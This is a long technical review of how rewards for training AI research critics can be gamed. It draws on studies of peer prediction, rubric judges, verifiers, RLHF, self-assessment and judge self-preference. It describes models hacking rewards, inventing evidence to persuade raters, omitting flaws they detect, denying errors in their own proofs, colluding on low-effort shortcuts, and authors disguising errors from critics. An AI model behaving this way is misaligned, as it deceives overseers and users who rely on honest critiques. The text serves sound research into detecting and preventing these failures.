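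Training with peer prediction restored most of the accuracy that a Llama model had lost when it was taught to deceive with 50,000 false answers. Scores from an ordinary AI judge worked less well than peer scores, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

This is an impressive result for such a weak expert, but the same training had little effect on a Llama model that hadn't been trained to deceive. The reward seems to have recovered knowledge the model already had, and there is no sign that it taught the model anything new. A research critic usually needs to get better at finding flaws, not just at reporting the ones it has found.

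The method also worked much better in some subjects than in others. Across topics in mathematics, average peer scores had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy. In the humanities the correlation was 0.02, and in general knowledge it was -0.56. Criticising a proof is probably more like the mathematics topics, but arguing about what matters in a social science paper could easily be more like the humanities ones.

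A stronger expert didn't help either. The scores of individual answers correlated with correctness at 0.19 when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, but at -0.16 when it had 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can work out most of an answer by itself, so it gains little from other answers. That explains a weak correlation better than a negative one. As the team recommends, a trainer should first test the expert on questions with known answers.

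Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty remains close to an equilibrium when participants have different background beliefs, provided there are enough participants and experts. The number needed for the proof grows with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. For texts of up to about 1,000 characters, their formula gives tens of thousands of each, while the training experiment had four participants and one expert. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't show this, so the case for using the method on long texts has to come from the experiments.

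### Shared mistakes and lone critics

Peer prediction rewards agreement that comes from reading the same paper, but two critics can also agree because they make the same mistake. Take the version of the tutoring study in which a lottery decided the places. Suppose two AI critics overlook the lottery and object to the control group, with the same probabilities as in the table for the missing pupils. Each earns 0.69 for a false criticism. A third critic that noticed the lottery and rightly said nothing would earn -0.56 when scored against either of them.

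This breaks the independence assumption, because what the two critics share comes from their training as well as from the paper. This is a particular risk with AI reviewers, because their points overlap more than people's do.

Qiu and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the number of deceivers among four participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a much smaller expert, the honest models mostly still scored higher. The team argues that peer prediction is more than a majority vote, because someone who understands a hard question can often guess what mistakes others will make. That may be true of a long worked answer, but a review normally lists the paper's flaws without mentioning how other reviewers are likely to misread it.

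A critic that finds a flaw others would probably miss has the opposite problem. Suppose only a footnote mentions the missing pupils, so a second reviewer has a 10% chance of noticing them even when the first has. If the language model still uses the probabilities in the table, reporting the flaw earns -0.43 on average and leaving it out earns 0.10, so the critic would learn to omit its best finding.

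In theory, accurate probabilities solve this. If the model correctly estimated that reviewers raise the objection on only 5% of such studies, and 10% of the time when another reviewer has raised it, reporting it would earn slightly more than not reporting it. But the average reward would be only about 0.02, and ordinary errors in a language model's estimates could easily outweigh that. A trainer most needs a good reward for the flaws that reviewers most often miss. The one reviewer in 79 who caught the planted flaw in Dudík's example would have had almost no chance of being paired with another who agreed.

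Critics could also settle on something easier than finding flaws. Suppose they all object to the sample size whenever a study has fewer than 100 participants, and half of all studies do. Their reports then match every time, and each critic averages 0.69, compared with 0.09 for honest reports about the missing pupils. Once the others do this, a critic that reads more carefully only lowers its own score. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work on peer grading that found an equilibrium in which everyone takes the same low-effort shortcut and no change would make everyone better off. The proof of truth-telling for AI models doesn't rule this out, because it applies to participants who misreport the answer they have reached, not to those who agree to answer an easier question. Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems don't cover collusion.

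Adding the abstract to the prompt removes some shortcuts, but not those that use details found only in the full paper, as the number of participants may be. A safer choice is to score the critic against human reviews, as GEM does. Xu and colleagues warn that if every reference review came from GPT-4o, GPT-4o might unfairly get the highest score. Using human references prevents AI critics from rewarding each other's habits. This method again rewards resemblance to human reviews, though it is harder to game through wording or length. The critic still gets no reward for finding a flaw that people overlook.

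Planted flaws make it easy to check how serious this problem is before training starts. The trainer can take a review that reports a planted flaw, delete that one point, and compare the scores of the two versions. If the shorter review scores higher when the flaw is one that few people notice, training on this reward will teach the critic to leave such flaws out.

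## How critics raise their reward without finding more real flaws

Peer prediction can teach a critic to leave out real flaws that few others notice. Many other rewards instead encourage the critic to make claims that are probably false. The smaller the penalty for a wrong claim, the more doubtful a claim can be and still raise the critic's expected reward.

### When a doubtful claim pays

Suppose a correct claim earns 1, a false one costs $c$, and silence earns 0. If a claim has a chance $p$ of being correct, making it earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average. This is positive when

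$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If false claims carry no penalty, any claim that might be right raises the critic's expected reward, as with a reward for detection alone. If the penalty $c$ is 1, a claim raises the expected reward when it is more likely right than wrong. If $c$ is 3, the claim must have a more than 75% chance of being right.

*Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) scores answers to mathematics problems with $c = 1$, so a right answer gets 1, a wrong one gets -1 and declining to answer gets 0. A solver writes several solutions to each problem, and a critic, called the verifier, judges each solution right or wrong. The system declines to answer if the verifier approves too few of them. With the smaller of two solvers, a simple majority vote scored 11.4 out of 100 and the full system scored 32.7. About 5 points of that gain came from choosing better answers, and the rest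 came from declining.

F1 has no explicit fine, but a bad point lowers precision. Take a review with $n$ points, of which $g$ are good, and suppose that each good point matches a different one of the paper's $m$ reference points. Precision is $g/n$, recall is $g/m$, and the formula for F1 simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2g}{n+m}$$

Now the critic considers one more point, which has a chance $p$ of being good and matching a new reference point. With it, the review would have $n+1$ points and on average $g+p$ good ones, so adding it pays if

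$$\frac{2(g+p)}{n+m+1} > \frac{2g}{n+m}$$

Multiplying out leaves $p(n+m) > g$, or

$$p > \frac{g}{n+m} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

The table applies this rule to the F1 scores of PaperCritic's base model at three stages. Its last column gives the cost $c$ that would produce the same threshold.

| Stage of training | F1 | Another point pays above | Equivalent cost of a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.11 | 6% | 0.06 |
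| After imitation | 0.17 | 8% | 0.09 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.45 | 23% | 0.29 |

So a critic as good as PaperCritic can still gain from a point that is wrong three times in four. The threshold rises as the critic improves, but it can never exceed 50%. (The threshold is higher for points that aren't among the reference points.)

Ryu and colleagues report that PaperCritic's reviews made an average of 6.6 points after imitation and 8.9 after reinforcement learning, and that each point became about two-thirds longer. But precision doubled over the same period, so the critic wasn't just guessing more often.

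If the reward checks only whether claims are true, a critic can meet any threshold with trivial ones, as in RLAC. In the forum post *The hard part isn't noticing when papers are bad* (2026), a researcher who often criticises papers argues that every paper has questionable methods "under sufficiently intense scrutiny" and that "finding a gotcha is cheap".

### Letting the critic state its confidence

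When a critic can only make a claim or stay silent, a hunch and a certainty look the same. A trainer could instead have it attach a probability $q$ to each point and score that probability with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best average score for stating one's true belief. One such rule is

$$S = 2qy - q^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the judge finds the point good and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score, adjusted so that a point with $q = 0$ earns nothing. If the point's true chance of being good is $p$, the average score is

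$$2qp - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

which is highest when $q = p$. A hunch with a 23% chance earns 0.05 on average if the critic states 23%, but loses 0.40 if it states 90%.

A critic still earns a little reward for a hunch when it states its probability honestly, so twenty hunches at 23% would earn slightly more on average than one flaw it is certain of. The trainer can prevent this by subtracting a fixed penalty for every point. With a penalty of 0.25, a point raises the critic's expected reward only if $p^2$ exceeds 0.25, meaning that its chance of being good is above 50%. The penalty is the same whatever probability the critic states, so the critic still maximizes its expected reward by stating the probability it believes.

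For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid people to judge whether computer programs were correct. Their payment scheme shows the effect of an improper rule.

| Stated confidence | Payment if right | Payment if wrong | Average for a pure guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 | $5 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 | $3 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 | $2 |

Someone who was guessing earned the most by claiming to be certain. The team wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn readers not to treat the stated confidence as a true probability.

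Even a proper rule can reward false claims, because $y$ is the judge's verdict, not the truth. If the judge usually accepts a certain kind of false claim, the critic gets the most reward by stating a high probability for it. The rule removes the reward for bluffing but not for exploiting the judge. None of the training experiments below used a proper rule.

### Calling everything wrong

The verifier built by Yang and colleagues reads a solution, writes an analysis and ends with "True" or "False". It earns a reward if that verdict is correct. In one training run, about 75% of the solutions were wrong, and the verifier soon drifted towards answering "False" to everything.

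When most solutions in the training data are wrong, a verifier can earn as much reward by always answering "False" as by reading carefully. Suppose a verifier that reads carefully recognises 80% of the wrong solutions and 60% of the right ones. On this data, where 75% of the solutions are wrong, it averages 0.75 (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6), the same as always answering "False". If half the solutions are right, careful reading earns 0.70 and always answering "False" earns 0.50. Yang and colleagues switched to equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, which they report solved the problem.

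A research critic that gives verdicts can also raise its reward by rejecting papers by default, since conferences reject most of them. Training on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers can counter this, but it can also make the critic accept too many. A verifier trained on data in which half the solutions are right will approve too many when three-quarters are wrong, so the trainer may need to correct for this afterwards.

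Balancing also affects only the verdicts. To prepare the verifier for reinforcement learning, the team took critiques written by a model that could see the correct solution, kept only those with the right verdict, and trained the verifier to imitate them. People checked 30 critiques from each of two such sets and found that 80% and 77% were accurate, while the rest reached the right verdict for bad reasons.

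### Turning assertions into questions

PaperCritic developed a behavior that is harder to interpret. Ryu and colleagues noticed three patterns in its reviews, counted how often each appeared before and after reinforcement learning, and compared review points with and without each pattern.

| Pattern | Share of points after imitation | After reinforcement learning | Difference in share judged sound | Difference in share matching a reference |
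|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can you" | 0.0% | 71.9% | +15.5 points | +6.0 points |
| "But it is unclear that" | 0.3% | 41.9% | +10.8 points | +7.1 points |
| Complaint about inconsistent notation | 0.3% | 9.5% | -25.1 points | -12.5 points |

One of the questions was a request for quantitative evidence that certain examples lay where the authors' theory placed them. The objection was that a test was missing, not that the theory was false. It was sound and matched a reference point.

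The questions could reflect proper caution. A critic that reads only the paper often can't know that a claim is false, but can see that the evidence for it is missing. If the tutoring study has no data on family income, "can you show that the two groups had similar incomes?" is more accurate than "the two groups had different incomes". The questions also matched reference points more often than other points did. A match requires a point to be at least as specific as the reference, so empty questions should have matched less often.

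The critic may also have learned to avoid claims that a judge can check. Its soundness model looks for false premises, and a question contains few explicit premises. Suppose the tutoring paper does contain a table of incomes. The question about incomes then falsely assumes that the comparison is missing, but the judge has to infer that assumption. If the critic had instead asserted that the paper never compares incomes, the mistake would be explicit.

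Both explanations are probably partly right. PaperCritic's precision was 48.2% with Gemini 3.8 Flash as grader and 47.4% with GPT-5.4, whose labels trained the soundness model, so the rise in precision isn't just a quirk of GPT-5.4. But both graders could be too lenient towards questions. Caution alone is also unlikely to explain why more than 70% of the points are phrased as "can you", because some flaws are obvious. For example, a critic that can see from the methods section that the authors dropped pupils from the analysis doesn't need to ask.

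A trainer could tell the explanations apart by rewriting a sample of the questions as assertions and having experts check both versions. If the experts accept the questions but reject the assertions because the paper contradicts their premises, the phrasing is hiding errors. If they reject the assertions only because these go beyond what the critic could know, the questions were the right choice. Ryu and colleagues leave the causes and possible remedies to future work.

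The notation complaints show that training can also spread habits that seem likely to lower the critic's reward. In one complaint, PaperCritic "corrected" an equation to the form it already had in the paper. The F1 threshold may explain this habit, since adding a point that is usually wrong can still raise the score, but it could also be an accident of training.

### Exploiting the judge's mistakes

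Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a model learns to exploit its judge. They trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should do, and the reward was the weighted share of items a judge marked as met. This is much like scoring a critic on how many reference points it covers.

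In one set of runs, the judge was GPT-4o-mini, an older, inexpensive model. A panel of three much stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked its judgments but was not used in training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical items and 76% of the scientific ones.

Every 25 training steps, the team measured what share of the items that had just begun to earn the model credit were rejected by all three panel members. This share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the apparent progress came from the judge's errors. On a separate medical test, the model lost a quarter of its gain after step 200, although its training reward was still rising.

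The judge made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. It gave full credit when the answer met only part of a requirement, credited points the answer only implied, or accepted a different claim on the right topic. A critic could exploit the same mistakes. For example, if the reference point is that the control group is unsuitable because its parents declined tutoring, a lenient judge might accept the remark that "the choice of control group raises concerns".

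A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, made far fewer of these mistakes, but the rubrics also had a weakness. In the medical run with this judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

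Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. The model could raise its score by adding material, much as a critic can exploit readers' preference for long reviews. The researchers call this link a correlation because they didn't retrain the model with different rubrics. PaperCritic's reward includes precision, which provides the penalty for incorrect additions that these rubrics mostly lack.

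In *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) trained a model to judge scientific writing, including how useful review comments are to authors. The model writes its reasoning and then a score, and earns a reward of 1.5 if the score matches the recorded one and 0.5 for any other valid score. In early experiments, models exploited this reward by discussing only the scoring criteria. If the right answers to a yes-or-no question are evenly split, a model that repeats the criteria and guesses earns 1.0 on average without considering the text.

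The team penalized very short and very long responses, partly to stop some from running on until they hit the length limit. The penalty doesn't address the underlying problem, because a medium-length response can also repeat the criteria.

### Giving way to pushback

A research critic may also have to respond when authors dispute its criticisms. It should withdraw a false criticism when they point to the page that refutes it, but keep a correct one when they merely insist it is wrong. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler version of this problem. A model answers a multiple-choice science question, then answers again after receiving a challenge, praise or a neutral request to check its work.

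If the reward depends only on the second answer, a model gets the same reward for correcting a mistake as for being right both times, and the same reward for abandoning a right answer as for being wrong both times. Xu and colleagues instead base the reward on the change between the first and second answers.

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.0 |
| Right | Right | 0.6 |
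| Wrong | Wrong | -0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | -1.0 |

The small penalty for staying wrong encourages the model to reconsider. When the team raised the penalty to 0.4, the model made fewer corrections and abandoned more right answers.

The next table gives a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's average results on three science tests. Each row adds one component to the row above, except the third, which replaces the second row's reward.

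| Version | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right after pushback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.78% | 2.68% | 45.40% |
| Reward for the second answer | 3.89% | 3.72% | 45.03% |
| Reward for the change | 7.54% | 3.33% | 50.12% |
| With the weights above | 7.27% | 2.17% | 51.24% |
| With extra weight on the second answer in training | 8.11% | 1.68% | 53.00% |
| With a separate model that settles the final answer | 13.54% | 4.58% | 55.59% |

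Rewarding only the second answer made the model switch more often both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, so accuracy almost stayed the same. Rewarding the change between answers mostly increased switches from wrong to right. The last step raised accuracy again, but the complete system abandoned about one in ten of its initially right answers, compared with about one in 17 for the untrained model. A trainer who wants a critic to keep its right answers would do better without that step.

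The differences in the right-to-wrong column are small. Judging by the percentages, the three tests have roughly 620 questions in total, so the fall from 2.68% to 1.68% represents about six answers.

The reward also gives a model a reason to get the first answer wrong on purpose, because it earns 1.0 for correcting a mistake but only 0.6 for being right twice. Xu and colleagues applied the training mainly to the second answer, which removed most of this incentive, and the accuracy of first answers hardly changed. Without this change, a critic trained this way could learn to make false criticisms so that it could be rewarded for withdrawing them later.

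The experiment differs from research criticism because it trains the model being criticized and each question has a known answer. With a real paper, the trainer would first need to know whether the critic or the authors were right.

### Persuading human raters

For a time, the paper by Wen and colleagues was the standard evidence that training on human approval teaches models to mislead people. They studied RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which, like CriticGPT's training, uses a reward model that predicts people's judgements. The models had to either answer a question about a long story and argue for their answer, or write a program. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program.

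The table shows how often they accepted a wrong output, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters approved more of the outputs, though hardly any more were correct. The trained models invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the stories. Their programs became harder to read and passed the simple tests that raters tried.

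Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that this training set-up was badly broken. The reward models never saw the story, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded good. The model being trained saw such a short extract that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, so it couldn't learn to be right and could only become more persuasive.

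Chandna and colleagues reran the story experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models enough of the text, used a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they went back to giving the models too little text but kept the other changes, the model learned little, and the reward hacking still didn't return. Missing text therefore explains why the original model failed to improve, but it may not explain all of the hacking.

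Wen's team replied that they deliberately gave raters limited information, because real raters lack time to read everything. This is true of many raters, but their paper presented the set-up as ordinary practice and didn't mention the restrictions. Chandna and colleagues' objection is also limited, because they didn't repeat the human ratings or retrain the programming model, and they accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead.

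The study is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but better evidence about what happens when the judge lacks the source and the model can't do the task. A research critic could easily be trained under those conditions. King and Worthington's AI judge ranked reviews without access to the papers, so as a source of reward it would resemble the reward models that weren't given the story.

### How much the remedies helped

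| Behaviour | Remedy | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling every solution wrong | Equal numbers of right and wrong solutions | Nearly every verdict "False" | Solved, according to the team |
| Exploiting a weak judge, medicine | A stronger judge | 65% of new credits wrong by the end | 15% to 21% throughout |
| Exploiting a weak judge, science | A stronger judge | 75% by the end | 19% to 28% throughout |
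| Satisfying the rubric with worse answers, medicine | A stronger judge | Quality falls by 2.26 on a 7-point scale | Falls by 0.95 |
| Satisfying the rubric with worse answers, science | A stronger judge | Falls by 1.65 | Falls by 0.31 |
| Repeating the scoring criteria | A length penalty | No figure | No figure |
| Abandoning right answers | A weighted reward for the change | 3.72% of questions | 1.68%, or 4.58% in the complete system |
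| Persuading without being right | Enough text for both models, plus a newer model | About 50% accuracy | 72% |
| Asking questions instead of asserting | None tested | – | – |

The stronger judge has the best-documented effect. It gave about one-seventh as many wrong credits as the weak one, though it made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. It also costs much more to run, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each combination of judge and field only once. A better judge can reduce wrong credits without asking the model to attempt less, whereas adjusting CriticGPT after training only traded missed bugs for invented ones, or the reverse.

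If a better judge is too expensive, the trainer may still be able to tell when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In training with the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through, within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked, while the weak judge's scores kept rising.

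A trainer could try the same check on a research critic, using the paper's reference points instead of the rubric. The check needs no second judge, but it can't reveal a serious flaw that is missing from the reference points.

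## Critics that judge their own work or train the authors they judge

A critic can also have a stake in its verdict, for example when it checks a proof it has just written or when its scores train an author model built from the same weights. A judgement is *self-serving* when it is biased towards a verdict that benefits the critic or a model like it.

A critic may be too lenient on its own work, or on work by an author it trains, because of bias or strategy. A biased critic misses flaws in text that resembles its own, and any reward it gains is a side effect. A strategic critic detects the flaws but leaves them out because a favourable verdict increases its reward. A trainer can reduce bias by changing the judge or disguising the text, but a strategic critic would adapt. Most measurements of AI judges concern bias, because they vary who wrote the text but not what the judge stands to gain.

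### Does a model mention the flaws it can detect?

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) tested whether a model fails to mention flaws it can recognise. They trained each model both to write summaries and to criticise them, so the critic had the same knowledge as the author. They then compared three ways of choosing one of the model's own answers to a question.

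| Way of picking the answer | Ability it measures |
|---|---|
| At random | Producing good answers |
| Of two answers, the one the model rates less likely to be flawed | Recognising flaws |
| Of two answers, the one with the milder critique, as judged by a person | Explaining flaws |

Suppose half of a model's answers are flawless and one answer is picked from each pair. Picking at random gives a flawless answer 50% of the time, and the most any method can reach is 75%, because both answers have flaws in a quarter of pairs. If picking by the model's ratings reaches 65% and picking by its critiques only 58%, the ratings seem to reflect some flaws that the critiques don't explain.

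On summaries, the models' ratings beat their critiques by about as much for big models as for small ones. Ratings also did better on a logic puzzle, but critiques did better on addition and a reading-comprehension test. OpenAI concluded that its models could detect some problems that they "can't or don't articulate".

The models were probably unable to describe the flaws in a summary, rather than withholding them, because they were trained to imitate people's critiques and got no reward for leaving flaws out. Saunders and colleagues also point out that a model could recognise a careless writer's style and guess that the summary is bad without knowing what is wrong with it.

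The models are long out of date, but the comparison would work for a research critic. The trainer could have the critic score both versions of the tutoring paper, the one with a lottery and the one in which parents decided. If the critic scores the second version lower but its review never mentions the parents, it has detected something it doesn't explain. This still happens, as when ProReviewer recorded errors in its log but left them out of its reviews.

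### A generator that approved its own proofs

DeepSeek's proof verifier is a critic used mainly to train a generator that writes proofs. When Shao and colleagues asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. It could improve the proof once the verifier had pointed out the flaws.

The generator may fail to report errors in its own proof because it doesn't notice them, not because it is dishonest. It could have corrected any error it noticed while writing, so the errors left in a finished proof are mostly ones it is bad at noticing. But its reward had also depended only on the verifier's score for the proof, so it was not rewarded for assessing its own work honestly.

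Shao and colleagues changed that. The generator now writes a proof and then an analysis of it, and earns

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_{\text{score}}$ and $R_{\text{meta}}$ work as they do in the verifier's own training, except that the generator's score has to match the verifier's instead of an expert's. The table assumes that the format is right and that whatever the analysis reports is true.

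| Flaw in the proof | Verifier's score | Reward for admitting it | Reward for claiming a perfect proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal, and the verifier catches it | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Minor, and the verifier catches it | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Fatal, but the verifier misses it | 1 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

Let $p$ be the chance that the verifier catches a fatal flaw. The average reward is $0.24p + 0.76(1-p)$ for admitting the flaw and $1-p$ for denying it, so admitting it gives a higher reward only if $p$ is above one-half. Changing the weights wouldn't move this threshold, because admitting a flaw raises the reward by the weight on self-assessment if the verifier catches the flaw and lowers it by the same amount if the verifier misses it.

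The weights also give the generator a larger reward for fixing a fatal flaw than for only admitting it (1 compared with 0.24). If the weights were reversed, admitting the flaw would earn 0.76, and the generator would have little incentive to fix it.

The training seems to have worked. Shao and colleagues report that on problems the finished model couldn't fully solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs. When it made 32 attempts at each problem, the attempt it scored highest was clearly better than the average attempt, although this comparison relied on the verifier's scores.

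The verifier is also not fully independent of the generator. In each round of training, the generator starts as a copy of the verifier, and the next verifier starts from a model that combines the skills of both. The two are therefore likely to miss the same flaws. For a flaw that both usually miss, $p$ is low, so the reward favours denying the flaw when the generator does notice it.

### Judges that favour their own kind

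A judge that often picks its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that, on hard questions, a judge may also prefer its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. The paper therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answers with how often it prefers the wrong answers of an equally capable model. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the score a judge gives each of its own answers and subtracts a reference judgement of that answer's quality.

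*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) kept the answers the same and changed the judge. The study used four families of open-weight models, with a larger model from each family as a competitor or judge in 9,312 comparisons. Judges saw output from another model in their family, but never their own. The table shows the share of available support each family's answers received, where 50% is the average.

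| Answers from | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

With answer quality held constant, the Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own families' answers equally. Without that control, Qwen would have looked very biased and Yi fair, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 points more than it supported other families' answers, while the Yi judge supported Yi's slightly less. Adding human verdicts on a subset of the answers as a further control barely changed the result.

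Much of the judges' preference for answers from related models may come from familiarity. On average, a judge gave each word or word fragment in a related model's answer about twice the probability it gave those in other answers. Accounting for this reduced the measured family preference by 61%. This is only a correlation, but it fits a bias towards predictable text better than an effort to help related models.

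Newer evidence is mixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every AI judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Removing the scoring rubric didn't weaken the effect. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced it by about 8%, so hiding the names is not much of a safeguard.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score models' selections, which reveal less about their source than prose does. The judges' preference for their own work disappeared when they didn't know whose selection they were scoring. But they gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own and lower scores to those labeled as another's, whether or not the label was true. So writing style and beliefs about authorship can each bias a judge.

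The labels come closest to testing whether a judge scores strategically, but the judge had nothing to gain from a higher score. A proper test would keep the text and the label the same and vary only the stakes, for example by telling the judge in half the cases that the winning model will replace the loser. Familiarity with the text couldn't explain any resulting change in the verdicts.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from machine-learning conferences, using word frequencies to detect AI assistance. It found that AI-assisted reviews were lenient towards all weak papers, and that weak papers were more often AI-assisted. This explains an apparent preference for AI-assisted papers at ICLR, where AI-assisted reviews gave those papers 0.63 points more than human reviews did, but gave ordinary papers only 0.25 points more.

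### Who wrote the good points in PaperSound-23K

The same question arises for the dataset behind PaperCritic. GPT-5.2 wrote 37.6% of its review points, people wrote the rest, and GPT-5.4 labelled all of them. Ryu and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 wrote 72.8% of the points labelled sound and substantive, while people wrote 81.1% of those labelled unsound. Combined with the dataset's totals, these figures give the following rates.

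| Written by | Review points | Labelled sound and substantive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 14,490 | About 1,710 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | About 8,730 | About 4,580 | 52% |

GPT-5.2's points may really be better. It was instructed to focus on the paper's main contributions, be specific and not invent missing experiments. The human reviewers were writing for authors and committees, and the dataset lists their remarks nearly word for word as separate points, which can make them look weaker than they did in context.

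Scientists also rated GPT-5.2 highly in the study by Kim and colleagues, but its lead over human reviewers there was 12 to 24 percentage points, compared with 40 under GPT-5.4's labels. The papers and standards differ, and ICLR reviewers may be worse than those at *Nature* journals, so quality could still explain the whole gap, though the gap is large.

Alternatively, GPT-5.4 may favour points like those it would write. It might find them easier to follow, or accept a false premise because it misreads the paper the same way GPT-5.2 does. It may also be too strict with human points, since it labelled at least a third of them unsound, nearly twice the share that students recruited for Ryu and colleagues' *ReviewScore* judged misinformed. But that gap could also come from strictness towards all points or a difference in definitions.

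Awuni and colleagues measured a family preference of 3 to 8 points. A preference of that size would explain only a small part of the gap, although their task, choosing between two chatbot answers, was different. The three students who checked 226 of the PaperSound-23K labels also agreed with GPT-5.4 about as well as with each other. If GPT-5.4 strongly favoured GPT-5.2 and the students didn't, they should have agreed with it less. Most likely, then, GPT-5.2's points are better and favouritism exaggerates the difference, but nobody has measured by how much.

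Ryu and colleagues could run a first test with existing data, because the students labelled both human and AI points. The test would compare the share of each called good, and check whether the gap between human and AI points is larger in GPT-5.4's labels than in the students' labels for the same points. Suppose the students call 20% of the human points good and 40% of GPT-5.2's, a gap of 20 percentage points. A gap of 40 percentage points in GPT-5.4's labels would then be twice what the students' labels support. General strictness matters less in this comparison because it lowers the rates for both human and AI points.

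Seven papers are too few for a precise answer, so a larger test should use more experts who don't know who wrote each point. A judge from another company would be cheaper, but it might also prefer AI prose in general. The trainer should also have the human points rewritten in GPT-5.2's style without changing their content, much as King and Worthington did with human reviews, and have GPT-5.4 label them again. If many more of them pass, style is affecting the labels. This seems possible because *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that changing only the wording of a paper can change an AI reviewer's verdict on it.

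These labels shape most of PaperCritic's training. If favouritism is common, PaperCritic is partly learning to resemble GPT-5.2 and gets too little reward for valid concerns that only people raise.

### Training an author on a critic's verdicts

A critic's errors have wider effects if its verdicts train an author model. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, worry that training on human approval leaves in place the errors that people don't notice. The same worry applies to training on an AI critic's approval.

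Suppose an author model makes ten errors per paper, five obvious and five subtle, and a critic catches 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Training could teach the author to remove the errors the critic catches or to disguise them as subtle ones.

| Stage | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Total | Errors the critic reports | Share it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
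| After the author removes what the critic catches | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.9 | 18% |
| After the author disguises what the critic catches | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 | 1.4 | 14% |

Both outcomes look like great progress to someone who sees only the critic's reports. In the first, the papers have half as many errors, and the only danger is that people trust a critic that now misses most of the remaining ones. In the second, the papers are no better than before. Bowkis and colleagues' claim that the remaining errors will be hard to catch requires only the first outcome, but they also warn that optimisation could make errors harder to spot over time.

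The problem they describe gets worse if the author and the critic are related, because the errors the critic has trouble noticing may then be the ones the author makes most often. Shared training also makes errors repeat across papers. In one of their examples, ten papers each provide evidence that a new AI system is safe, but all rely on the same doubtful assumption. Someone who treats the papers as independent evidence will be far too confident that the system is safe, and a critic that accepts the assumption will approve all ten.

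The evidence on AI reviewers fits the first half of the argument, because they miss many errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two open-weight models on 165 ICLR submissions. The models detected 12.1% of the verified errors, or 22.2% with an added sentence instructing them to verify the paper. Newer models do much better on some kinds of error, but an author trained against either of these two would have had little reason to fix most of its mistakes.

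*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated the whole publishing process. DeepSeek models wrote papers on the same topics as 100 human-written ICLR submissions, and another DeepSeek model reviewed both the AI-written and human-written papers. The AI-written papers won 66% of the comparisons with human papers on the same topic and lost 26%. Human judges didn't share this preference.

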